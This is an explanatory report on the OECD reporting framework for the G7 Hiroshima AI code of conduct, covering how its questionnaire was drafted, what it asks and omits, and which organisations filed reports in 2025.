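# The OECD reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI code of conduct and its first company reports

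## The Hiroshima code and why the G7 asked for company reports

The Hiroshima AI Process reporting framework is a voluntary scheme in which organisations that develop advanced artificial intelligence answer a common list of questions about how they manage its risks. Anyone can read the answers online. The questions follow a code of conduct that the G7 governments issued in October 2023, and the OECD runs the scheme on their behalf. It opened in February 2025, and the first reports appeared that April. The OECD (2026) has since launched a revised questionnaire, Version 2.0.

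The G7 is a forum of seven large democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. Its presidency rotates every year, and was held by Japan in 2023 and Italy in 2024. The G7 cannot make law and has no permanent staff, so its leaders usually turn to a body with staff and experience for lasting work. For AI, that body has been the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries that produces statistics, policy research and non-binding standards. Its standards include the 2019 Recommendation on AI, which the OECD (2024) describes as the first intergovernmental standard on the subject.

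### The code and its 11 actions

G7 leaders met in Hiroshima in May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. In their communiqué, they told ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), a working group that would discuss generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images and the like, by the end of the year. The leaders suggested governance, copyright, transparency and foreign information manipulation as topics.

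The main result came on 30 October, when the leaders welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct in the G7's *Joint Statement by Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Leaders* (2023) and called on developers to commit to the code. On 1 December, the digital ministers of the G7 (2023) combined both with an OECD report on generative AI and a programme of joint projects in a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". The ministers also extended the principles to everyone who builds or uses AI, but the code still applied only to developers.

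Its full title is the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Shortened, the 11 actions are:

1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release.
2. Find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release.
3. Publish each system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses.
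4. Share information and report incidents across industry, government, civil society and academia.
5. Adopt and disclose policies for AI governance and risk management.
6. Invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders.
7. Use watermarks or other content provenance methods, where feasible, so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
8. Prioritise research that reduces societal, safety and security risks.
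9. Prioritise AI for the world's greatest challenges, such as climate, health and education.
10. Help develop international technical standards and, where appropriate, adopt them.
11. Manage the data that goes into systems, and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Most of the actions come with several paragraphs of detail. Under action 1, for instance, the G7 listed seven kinds of danger for developers to consider in testing: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; harm to health and safety, including through control of physical systems; models that copy themselves or train other models; bias and other harms to individuals and communities; threats to democracy and human rights; and chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity.

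The code sets no minimum amount of testing, no deadline for reporting an incident, and no level of danger at which a developer must stop. It describes "advanced AI systems" as including "the most advanced foundation models and generative AI systems", so a company with a mid-range model cannot tell whether the code covers it. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses.) Phrases like "where appropriate" soften most of the actions in the code.

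Some of this looseness was deliberate. The G7 offered the code as voluntary guidance while governments worked out more lasting rules, and accepted that jurisdictions would apply it differently. The code also had a recent model in the commitments made at the White House that July. The American developer Inflection AI endorsed the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* and described it as building on those commitments.

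A company can endorse the code without disclosing what it does to follow it. Two developers could truthfully say they follow action 1 when one ran in-house tests for a week and the other had outsiders test for months, and nobody would know which was which without asking.

### Some terms

A developer builds AI models or applications, and a deployer puts them to use. A bank that runs its customer-service chatbot on another company's model is a deployer. Many companies are both. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Some interviewees whose employers both developed and used AI were unsure which role to put first when describing their organisation.

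The testing methods under action 1 include red teaming, which means attacking a system or trying to make it misbehave to find weak points before someone hostile does. Action 3 includes a public report for every significant new release. Large developers commonly do this by publishing a system card with a model, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits and test results.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards. For example, a company might promise tighter security for any model that can give a novice real help in making a biological weapon. The code contains no capability thresholds, but some developers have written their own, often in documents with names like "responsible scaling policy" or "safety framework".

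### From a promise of monitoring to a questionnaire

The G7 had promised in the code to introduce "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable". Its ministers repeated the promise in December 2023 and left the work to the incoming Italian presidency.

Italy took up the code at a G7 ministers' meeting in Trento. In the Trento Declaration of 15 March 2024, the G7 (2024) ministers committed to developing ways to monitor how organisations apply the code, with the OECD's support. The monitoring would cover only organisations that had volunteered. According to an annex, its purposes are to foster accountability in the development of advanced AI and to understand "the impact and effectiveness of the Code of Conduct".

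"Tools and mechanisms" could have included outside inspections and independent tests. By June the idea had narrowed to a "reporting framework", which the leaders looked forward to trying out, according to the communiqué from their Apulia summit that the OECD quotes in its invitation to the pilot. They also planned a "brand", a label to support the code's use, according to the Prime Minister of Canada. Companies were by then collecting voluntary commitments from several governments, and the OECD argued that a single framework could simplify reporting for those that operate in more than one jurisdiction.

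The OECD drew up the questions with help from a task force. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations in the task force, 14 of them companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Databricks, Google, Google DeepMind (listed separately, although Google's parent company owns it), iGenius, Leonardo, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC, NTT, OpenAI and OpenText. They include developers of the largest models, an Italian defence group (Leonardo) and a Japanese telecoms company (NTT). The other three organisations are the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the French national testing laboratory LNE, and SaferAI, a French non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk.

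So most of the advice came from companies that the OECD would later ask to answer the questions, and several of them did report. There is a decent case for this. The scheme is voluntary, so the questions must be ones that companies are able and willing to answer, and developers know their own testing better than OECD officials do. But companies that help write a form they will later fill in have a reason to steer it away from awkward subjects. SaferAI was the only advocacy or watchdog group on the list.

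### The pilot, and what changed after it

The OECD tested a draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. The Italian G7 Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July, but the OECD and the G7 ministers both give 19 July. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part. Five of the countries were G7 members (the United States, Japan, Germany, Canada and the United Kingdom), and the others were Switzerland, Spain, Israel, Denmark and the Netherlands. No organisation came from France or from Italy, which was running the project. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes, universities, and consulting firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

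The 20 participants answered the questions and commented on them, action by action. The G7 decided to keep the submissions confidential so that participants would speak freely, and the OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) gives only totals. Participants liked the draft's wide coverage and how closely it followed the code. Their complaints were mostly about the effort of answering. Fourteen wanted the OECD to merge repetitive questions, 13 wanted freer formatting, such as bullet points and links, and 12 wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples. Nine asked for explanations of ambiguous terms, among them "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". Six asked for a better fit with other voluntary schemes. Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of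 these were worried about exposing confidential or commercially sensitive information.

The OECD's *Pilot phase* document, the draft of the framework, had 53 numbered questions arranged under the 11 actions. To meet these requests, the drafters cut the number to 39 in the final *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* and arranged the questions under seven themes. Part of the reduction is only a change in numbering, because the drafters combined several of the old questions under one new number, but respondents no longer have to repeat themselves from one action to the next.

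The form of the answers also changed, which matters more to anyone who wants to compare companies. In the draft, 25 of the 53 questions began with a yes/no box, usually followed by space to elaborate. The final version has only one such box, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, and nearly everything else is open text. Open text lets a company explain details that a bare "yes" can hide, but yes/no answers are easier to count. To find out how many companies have a programme for detecting insider threats, a reader now has to go through every answer and decide what each company meant, whereas the draft's yes/no boxes would have made this a matter of minutes.

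Two questions in the draft do not appear as separate questions in the final version. One was about when in a system's life the developer evaluates it, and the other was about how the organisation complies with the law in different jurisdictions. The drafters added a question about the sources of training data, including the work of labelling it, which is a sensitive subject for companies facing copyright claims. That addition is evidence against the suspicion that the companies simply removed whatever they disliked. Because the pilot submissions are confidential, outsiders cannot tell which organisation wanted which change.

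Participants had asked for definitions, but the final questionnaire contains none, and its first question leaves each organisation to say what it regards as an unreasonable risk. They had also raised the possibility of different levels of disclosure, such as publishing only aggregate results, but the OECD publishes every report in full.

The Italian presidency announced the finished framework on 23 December 2024, and the OECD opened it to submissions on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025). Thirteen companies had already pledged to report, and the OECD invited the first submissions by 15 April.

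### The stated aims, and the limits of a self-report

The Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) states that the framework aims to promote transparency and accountability among developers, make their measures against risk easier to compare, and help identify and spread good practice. At the launch, the OECD emphasized comparison, saying that companies would for the first time be able to provide "comparable information" about how they manage AI risks.

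This list omits one of the purposes from Trento, which was to find out whether the code has any effect. A questionnaire would be a poor tool for that, because a company can describe what it does now, but its answers cannot show what it would have done without the code.

The reports are self-reports, and readers can easily mistake them for stronger assurance. On the security of model weights, for example, a company describes its own controls for protecting the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would most want to copy. An auditor would examine evidence, such as access records, and give an independent opinion on whether the controls work. A certifier would check the controls against a published standard and issue a certificate if they passed. A regulator could require the controls by law and penalise a company that lacked them.

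A company must attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. Under the OECD's rules, staff then check that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they do not assess the substance of the answers. The OECD lists reporting organisations on its website under the HAIP "brand" and warns that a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code. The heaviest sanction in the rules is removal from that list, which can follow if an organisation turns out to have acted out of line with its report. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* keeps the same limits on checking.

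Ema and her co-authors accept that someone should verify what companies disclose, but suggest that external audits might work better in mechanisms separate from HAIP. They would rather treat HAIP as "credit for transparency efforts", because they worry that companies that expect a grade may decide not to report at all.

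## What the questionnaire asks and how a report is filed

Since the OECD does not assess the answers, the wording of the questions largely decides how much a reader can learn from a report. Organisations that reported in 2025 answered the first version, which has 39 questions in seven sections. Each question has a number and a letter, so 2g is the seventh question of section 2. Beside each section's title, the OECD lists the actions of the code that the section covers:

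| Section | Questions | Actions of the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Transparency reporting on advanced AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 4. Organisational governance, incident management and transparency | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Content authentication and provenance | 2 | 7, 10 |
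| 6. Research and investment in safety and against societal risks | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Advancing human and global interests | 4 | 9 |

The questionnaire covers all 11 actions, but unevenly. Technical standards (action 10) appear in five sections, while publishing a system's capabilities and limitations (action 3), the action closest to the scheme's purpose, appears only in section 3.

### The questions, section by section

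In Section 1, an organisation explains how it defines and classifies risks (1a) and how it looks for them (1b). The most demanding question, 1c, is about how the organisation tests whether a model or system is fit to leave development. A thorough answer would describe the tests, who runs them and what happens when a system does badly. Question 1f covers whether and how independent experts help to assess risks, and whether third parties have a way to report problems. The other questions deal with incident reports (1d), metrics and rewards for reporting flaws (1e), standards (1g), and work with other organisations to reduce risks (1h).

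In section 2 the organisation describes what it does about the risks it finds, including how test results lead to action (2b), how it handles bias in training data (2d) and how it protects copyrighted material (2e). Question 2g, on security, has the most parts, with eight. These include access to unreleased model weights, the storage of algorithms and datasets, how often the organisation reviews its security measures, and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats, meaning employees or contractors who might steal or leak something. Full answers would give readers a good idea of how hard it would be to steal the company's models, but they would also help anyone trying to do so, so a public document is unlikely to contain that much detail.

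Section 3 concerns what the organisation publishes. In 3a it states whether it issues clear documentation of what its systems can and cannot do, how often it updates this documentation, and how it deals with new releases. It also selects what the documentation contains from a list that includes the results of safety and security evaluations, the results of red teaming, and assessments of harms such as discrimination. This is the closest the OECD comes to asking for test results, but the organisation only has to say which kinds of result it publishes elsewhere. In 3b it explains how it shares the outcomes of its risk evaluations with governments, academics and others. The OECD softened the question about sources of training data (3d) with the words "as appropriate".

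Section 4 covers how the organisation runs itself, including where risk management sits in its governance and when it revises its policies (4a), how it trains staff (4b), and whether it records its responses to reported incidents (4d). In 4f, a company states whether it shares information about AI incidents with other stakeholders and whether it reports on them publicly. This is one of the few questions where either plain answer is informative, because a "no" is uncomfortable for a company that has endorsed a code that includes incident reporting, and readers can check a "yes" on public reporting by looking for the reports.

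Section 5 has two questions. Question 5a covers how users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system. Question 5b covers watermarks, labels and other provenance methods, including how the organisation uses them and whether it follows standards. Answers to 5b are easier to check than most, such as those about a company's insider-threat programme, because an outsider with the right tool can examine the company's images for the marks it says it adds.

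The four questions in section 6 are about research. They cover safety and trustworthiness in general (6a), content provenance (6b), joint projects and investments (6c), and the organisation's research or investment to reduce socio-economic and environmental risks (6d). These risks could include job losses and data centres' electricity use. The pilot draft had a question about the socio-economic and environmental benefits of AI, but none about these risks. Like the addition on training data, 6d is a new question that companies had no obvious reason to want.

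Section 7 covers benefits. The OECD asks for examples of research to increase them (7a), support for digital literacy (7b), and projects that serve the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals (7c), 17 aims for 2030 ranging from ending hunger to protecting the oceans. A company can answer these questions with one favorable example each. Question 7d, on work with civil society and community groups, is the most demanding because a good answer would name the partners, who could confirm or dispute it.

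### How the wording shapes the answers

Twenty-one of the 39 questions begin with "how", "what", "when" or "describe how", so the organisation has to describe something. The other 18 begin with "does", "is" or "are" and can grammatically be answered with just "yes" or "no". Only one of these, 1d, on the use of incident reports, has a yes/no box. For 11 of the other 17, the OECD adds a prompt for more detail, such as "If so, how?", a set of sub-questions or a request for examples. The remaining six (1g, 3c, 3d, 3e, 4h and 6c) have an open text box and no such prompt. They include the question on training data, which a company could answer in full with "Yes, where appropriate".

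In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) blame this style of question for part of the vagueness they found in the reports. They are probably right, but a "how" question doesn't guarantee detail either. Reports have no page limit, minimum length or set format, so a company can answer "How does your organization protect privacy?" with a paragraph saying that it takes privacy seriously.

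Eight questions (1e, 1f, 2f, 2g, 3a, 4a, 4f and 5b) each combine two or more separate ones. The form would have 56 questions if each part were counted separately, leaving aside follow-ups like "If so, how?". Combining questions makes it easy to skip a part unnoticed. For example, a company could write three solid paragraphs under 2g about data centres and staff passwords and never mention insider threats. OECD staff check that every question has an answer, but the rules don't cover partial answers to combined questions.

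Question 1e combines both problems. It has three parts: whether the organisation uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk and "with what caveats", whether a wide range of people can report vulnerabilities and incidents to it, and whether it rewards those who do. A company could answer the first part completely by writing that it uses both kinds of metric, that scores on standard tests may not reflect real use, and that experts therefore review them. The reader would still not know the name of a single metric, what any system scored, or what score would worry the company. If the company then described its bug bounty (payments to outsiders who find flaws) at some length, the whole answer would look substantial.

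The OECD's pilot draft, *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), had a better version of this question. It asked "What metrics are employed for quantitative risk evaluation?" and then asked about the limitations of the evaluations and when in a system's life they take place. The metrics question lacked the asterisk that most of the others had, so companies may have been free to skip it. When the drafters merged these questions, they kept the request for limitations but dropped the request to name the metrics.

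In the pilot, organisations that had adopted international standards had to state which ones. In the final version, the OECD mentions "international technical standards or best practices" three times (1g, 4h and 5b) but never asks companies to name them. Because of the words "or best practices", a company that follows no formal standard can truthfully answer yes.

Other changes made the questions require fuller answers. Pilot participants could tick "yes" to confirm that they tested in secure environments and that their tests informed how they handled risks. In the final form, respondents have to explain when and how they test securely (2c) and how the results lead to action (2b). Overall, the merging looks more like an effort to shorten the form than to weaken it, although it removed some of the most specific questions.

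It also left much of the repetition that pilot participants had complained about. The phrase "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" appears nearly unchanged in 1b, 2h and 4e, and questions 1e and 1f both concern ways for outsiders to report problems. In June 2025, Ema and colleagues told an OECD workshop that the questions were still "too long and repetitive". The repetition is a nuisance for readers as well as for the people filling in the form, since anyone who wants to know how a company deals with incidents has to check 1d, 1e, 1f, 2h, 4d, 4e and 4f.

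Most questions are about "your organization", but 1c is about "the model's/system's fitness", and several others could be about either. The company staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed did not know whether to write about particular models or about company-wide policy. A developer with one heavily tested flagship model and several lightly tested small ones could answer 1c about the flagship alone, and its report would be accurate but would leave out the small models.

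*Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a guide for organisations preparing a report, therefore recommends stating at the start whether the answers cover a model, a service or the whole organisation. The first version did not require this. Version 2.0 sorts the questions by role, so that model developers, application developers and deployers can each concentrate on their own.

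### What the OECD does not ask

A company can answer all 39 questions without naming any of its models, giving any test results or saying how many incidents it had in the past year. In section 6 it describes its research and investment, but not how much it spends. Under 1c it describes how it tests systems before they leave development, but it need not say what result would make it hold back a release. The OECD also does not ask whether the company has missed any of its earlier commitments.

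The most surprising omission from the final questionnaire is the list of dangers that the G7 gave under action 1 of the code. In the pilot, the OECD printed the whole list above the first questions and asked how organisations identify those risks. Question 1b in the final version refers only in general terms to vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. None of the 39 questions mentions chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the use of AI for hacking, or models that copy themselves. (The security questions in 2g cover attacks on the company's systems, not attacks that its models might help with.) The questions do name bias, privacy and disinformation. A developer of very capable models can therefore file a complete report without mentioning biological weapons, and a reader cannot tell whether the company didn't test for that danger or tested for it but wasn't asked.

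Some of the gaps have good explanations. Bogen and colleagues describe the framework as "a bird's-eye view" of how an institution behaves, rather than documentation of individual models and datasets. Large developers release several models a year, so test scores in a yearly report would soon be out of date and fit better in system cards. Incident counts would mislead without a shared definition, because a company that looked harder would find more incidents and appear worse. Companies regard their budgets as commercially sensitive.

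These reasons do not cover everything. The result that would stop a release and the record of missed promises are facts about an organisation that change slowly enough for a yearly report. The same is true of several points that Bogen and her co-authors would like reports to address, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams, who has the authority to decide in a high-risk situation, and whether the board oversees any of this. The OECD comes close to these points in question 4a, "How has AI risk management been embedded in your organization's governance framework?", but a company can answer that with an organisation chart.

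A company can volunteer any of this, since the text boxes are open-ended. But if a report omits a fact that companies weren't asked for, readers can infer very little from the omission.

### From an account to a published report

The OECD lets any organisation report if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group that works on AI policy), or has signed up to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. Infosys, for example, reports from India, which is not an OECD member but belongs to the Global Partnership.

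The scheme sets no minimum size for organisations and does not test how advanced their technology is. It is for those that develop or deploy "advanced AI systems", but according to Bogen and colleagues the OECD defines these as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A system that recommends products in an online shop would qualify. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems, but the OECD still published its report.

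Organisations do most of the work before they open the web form. In the handbook, Ema and colleagues advise them to appoint a coordinator, gather existing policies and publications, decide what the report will cover, hold meetings across departments, and get management's approval. Microsoft started from documents it already had, including its Frontier Governance Framework and its responsible AI transparency report, and passed drafts between its legal, technical and policy teams.

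KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, saved time by having a generative AI model draft answers from public sources, which took seconds. Staff then checked the drafts by hand. The company valued this method partly because it kept confidential material out, but the first draft therefore contained only information KDDI had already made public. Other companies told Ema and colleagues in interviews that they had to collect new information internally, and several Japanese ones found it hard to explain the exercise to the departments involved. The OECD's date for first reports, 15 April 2025, added to the difficulty because many Japanese companies close their financial year at the end of March.

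To file, someone at the organisation creates an account on the OECD's website with a name, work email address and job title, which the OECD uses to authenticate the answers. During the pilot, participants had to complete and submit the form in one session. In the finished version, users can save their work and return to it, according to the OECD's *G7 reporting framework* portal. The OECD also provides the questions as a document, so colleagues can draft the answers together before one of them enters the text online.

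An organisation must answer every question, but an answer can be very short. The handbook accepts "Not applicable to this system" where a question does not fit, and advises organisations to write "Not yet implemented" instead of leaving a box blank. The second piece of advice is good because readers learn more from an admission that a company has no watermarking yet than from a paragraph about how much it values authenticity.

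The last step is the attestation. By submitting the report, the organisation confirms that, to the best of its knowledge, its information is "accurate and truthful at the time of submission". The attestation therefore remains true if the company drops a safeguard the month after it files, or if the people who wrote the report did not know that a policy existed only on paper. The questionnaire has no line for a senior executive to sign, although under the present terms the organisation also confirms that it has all the internal authorisations it needs.

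OECD staff then make their three basic checks, on the country, the completeness of the form and the links. They may also request a further submission between yearly reports, or supporting information that the OECD will not publish. This second power is an odd one for a body that does not assess the substance of what it receives, and the rules contain no explanation of what staff would do with the material. (The effect of all this on accountability is the subject of a later section.)

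The OECD publishes the answers in full under the submitting organisation's name. In its current disclaimer, the OECD states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" submissions before publication, so the organisation is solely responsible for leaving out confidential information. The form has no confidential annex where a company could describe its defences against the theft of model weights to a few officials without making them public. The OECD could request such details privately, but otherwise it has only the published information.

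The OECD accepted reports on a rolling basis after 15 April 2025, but that date was not a strict deadline. In the OECD's online table, the first 19 reports are dated from 15 February to 23 April, five of them after 15 April. The table calls these publication dates, but they look more like filing dates, because Bogen and colleagues say the first 19 reports were published at the beginning of May.

### Yearly updates and the HAIP brand

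The OECD has been inconsistent about whether organisations must update their reports. Under its rules, an organisation "must" complete the form at least every 12 months, and the OECD may remove it from the brand page if it does not. But in its launch statement, the OECD (2025) said organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually", and when it launched Version 2.0 it "invited" them to do so. The handbook takes a middle course. The OECD notifies the contact person once a report has gone unchanged for more than a year, and may take the report down if the organisation takes no action.

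In practice the update is voluntary. By the end of November 2026, nine of the 25 organisations that had reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not filed again. All nine were past the 12-month limit, and six had last reported more than 18 months earlier. Their old reports were still in the OECD's table. One advantage of this leniency is that readers learn more from old reports with visible dates than they would if the OECD deleted them.

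When Ema and colleagues wrote their handbook in late 2025, an updated report replaced the earlier one on the website, so readers could no longer see what had changed. The table now lists the 2025 and 2026 reports separately for organisations that filed in both years, so readers can compare them. It includes NTT's reports from April 2025 and from 2026, but still not the update the company submitted in September 2025.

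An organisation that commits to the code and completes the form is listed under the HAIP brand. According to the OECD's *HAIP Brand* page, the brand's emblem has a cherry blossom for Japan's G7 presidency, an olive tree for Italy's, and roots shaped like a neural network. In June 2025, Ema and colleagues recommended that the OECD let companies display the logo themselves, as one of several ways to make the scheme more visible and trusted.

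Companies see a benefit to their reputations. SoftBank wrote in the handbook that taking part had strengthened its standing as a "responsible AI company". But a listing is neither an endorsement nor a certification, and a company that honestly described weak security would get the same listing as one with excellent security. The OECD also says that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework, so a company cannot use its report to prove that it meets, for example, the European Union's AI Act.

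## Which organisations reported in 2025, and why

Twenty-five organisations filed reports in 2025, but many accounts give a lower number because they rely on earlier counts. The first 19 reports appeared in April. TELUS Digital, the digital-services arm of the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, followed on 28 May with its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, therefore covers 20 organisations.

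Four more reported in the autumn: Milestone, a Danish maker of video software, on 15 October; Amazon on 31 October; the industrial group Hitachi on 13 November; and ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, on 18 November. These brought the total to the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues studied. The Indian IT company Infosys filed the last report of the year on 29 December.

The OECD's own accounts of these totals are slightly confusing. On its current page about the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the OECD counts 25 reports in the first round and says it analysed them in its 2025 paper, but five of the 25 came in after that paper. Its original announcement, *A milestone in international AI transparency*, gives the correct total of 19 but names Rakuten twice, so its list has 20 entries.

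Sources also disagree about when the first reports came out. Bogen and her co-authors say the beginning of May, *Reporting Framework* by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications says April, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy's page *Hiroshima AI Process* says 22 April. For most of the reports, 22 April is probably right. The original web version of the report by West Lake research & education service (2025) is dated 22 April. The OECD's table now gives 17 March for that report, which is probably the filing date.

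### The 24 reports by country, size and length

Bogen and colleagues list the 24 organisations that had reported by late November, with the length of each report. They use the OECD's size classes, in which large organisations have 250 or more employees, medium ones 50 to 249, and micro ones fewer than 10.

| Organisation | Country | Size | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | United States | Large | 60 |
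| TELUS Digital | Canada | Large | 43 |
| Salesforce | United States | Large | 34 |
| OpenAI | United States | Large | 30 |
| Google | United States | Large | 28 |
| KYP.ai | Germany | Medium | 27 |
| Amazon | United States | Large | 23 |
| TELUS | Canada | Large | 23 |
| MGOIT | Romania | Micro | 22 |
| Hitachi | Japan | Large | 18 |
| Milestone | Denmark | Large | 18 |
| NEC | Japan | Large | 18 |
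| Fujitsu | Japan | Large | 17 |
| KDDI | Japan | Large | 17 |
| SoftBank | Japan | Large | 15 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | South Korea | Medium | 14 |
| Rakuten | Japan | Large | 14 |
| Preferred Networks | Japan | Large | 13 |
| West Lake research & education service | United States | Micro | 13 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Large | 12 |
| NTT | Japan | Large | 12 |
| ABEJA | Japan | Medium | 10 |
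| Anthropic | United States | Large | 10 |
| Data Privacy and AI | Germany | Micro | 9 |

Nine of the 24 are Japanese and seven are American. Eighteen are large, three are medium-sized and three are micro. No organisation from the United Kingdom, France or Italy reported in 2025, although Italy held the G7 presidency that produced the framework. (Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company reported from the United States.)

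The reports total 500 pages, including the questions, which every report reprints. An organisation's size is a poor predictor of its report's length. MGOIT has fewer than ten employees, but its report is more than twice as long as Anthropic's. Nationality is a better predictor. No Japanese report is longer than 18 pages, while five of the seven American reports have 23 or more.

### From frontier developers to a preparatory school

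Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Microsoft and Amazon also train large models, though both are better known in this field for selling computing power and other companies' models through their cloud services. AI21 Labs and Preferred Networks develop language models on a smaller scale. Most of the other large reporters mainly add AI to an existing business. KDDI, NTT, SoftBank and TELUS are telecoms operators, Fujitsu and NEC sell IT services, and Salesforce sells software for managing customers.

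The smallest reporters are very different. Fayston Preparatory School's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) has a single author, who writes in the first person about a plan for governing AI in schools that nobody had yet put into use. The red teaming, staff training and incident log it describes are all only planned, but several answers begin with "Yes", including the one on whether the school shares information about AI incidents.

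Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy that helps clients follow the European Union's AI Act and various technical standards, produced the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). The report appears to be the work of one person, who writes "I'm not a developer" three times and mostly describes the advice given to clients. The answer about watermarks and standards for them is "no, not yet. How can we find the standards?"

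West Lake research & education service is a division of an American body called Palo Alto Research, which it says uses "thousands of experts" to review proposals. That is a surprising number for an organisation with fewer than ten employees. The experts may be outsiders who sit on its technical committees, but West Lake does not explain this in its answer on how it classifies risks.

These organisations could report even though they seem far from the intended readers of a code for "the most advanced AI systems". The G7 wrote in the code that endorsers could come from academia, civil society, and the private and public sectors. The OECD then defined an advanced AI system so broadly that almost anyone who uses AI could report.

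Fayston was able to report because nobody checks whether an organisation has an AI system of any kind. Its report describes only a plan for one, which would not meet even a broad definition.

Some company staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed saw this vagueness as an advantage. It allowed organisations to take part if they work with small language models, models whose weights anyone can download, or systems that look up documents before they answer. It also left room for AI agents, which take actions with tools over several steps. A strict definition written in 2023 might have excluded many of these.

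The disadvantage is that the number of reports is a poor measure of how much advanced AI the scheme covers, because Fayston's report counts the same as Google's. Perhaps five of the 25 reports are useful for learning how developers handle the dangers of the most capable models, and Amazon's was not available until the end of October.

### Who promised to report, and who stayed away

When the OECD launched the framework in February 2025, it named 13 companies that had pledged to report. Six were American (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce) and seven were Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank). Twelve filed by 23 April, but Amazon was more than six months late.

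So the pledges were a good guide to which companies would report. The other seven of the first 19 organisations had made no pledge at the launch: TELUS, AI21 Labs, KYP.ai, MGOIT, Fayston, West Lake, and Data Privacy and AI. Of these, only TELUS and AI21 Labs were large.

The organisations that helped to design the questionnaire have a weaker record of reporting. The OECD lists 17 in its task force, and six of them reported under their own names in 2025: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NEC, NTT and OpenAI. If Amazon's report also counts for Amazon Web Services, and Google's for Google DeepMind, the total is eight. Bogen and colleagues likewise found that fewer than half had reported. The Canadian software company OpenText filed in 2026, bringing the total to nine, just over half.

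The other eight had still not reported by the end of November 2026. They are Databricks, DFKI, iGenius, Leonardo, LNE, Meta, Mistral AI and SaferAI. LNE and SaferAI have less to report because LNE tests other organisations' products and SaferAI assesses other companies' safety work, but that is a weak excuse because the scheme accepted a report from a consultancy. The absence of Meta and Mistral matters more, because both have released widely used models and advised the OECD on what to ask.

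xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was not in the task force, did not pledge in 2025 and has not reported. Neither have Apple or Nvidia. Mistral was on the list of companies that pledged in May 2026 to use Version 2.0, but the OECD did not list Meta or xAI there.

Bogen and colleagues do not say why any of these companies were absent, so explanations are guesses. The companies may have seen little to gain. Bogen and colleagues argue that companies seeking a better reputation may have less reason to take part when outsiders cannot easily tell strong practices from weak ones. Meta had helped draw up the questions, so lack of awareness can hardly explain its absence.

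Smaller organisations have more ordinary obstacles. Bogen and her co-authors surveyed 110 people, of whom researchers were the largest group, and also held interviews. They heard that deciding what to include takes time, and that small companies may lack the staff and policy knowledge to do it. Some specialised companies thought the scheme was mainly for developers of foundation models. About half of those surveyed had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail. The real level of awareness is probably lower, because the researchers recruited people through LinkedIn, professional mailing lists and Slack channels, where they were likely to find people already interested in AI policy. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all reported, are donors to Brookings, one of the two organisations behind the study.)

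Some companies that promote the scheme have not reported under it. The HAIP Partners Community is a group of companies and international organisations that helps governments apply the code and encourages developers to report. Bogen and colleagues found that most of the developers and deployers in the group had reported. But CAIDP lists Adobe, IBM and the security company Palo Alto Networks as members, and none of the three had reported by the end of November 2026.

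### The countries that the rules exclude

Developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot report from their home country, because China meets none of the OECD's conditions for eligibility.

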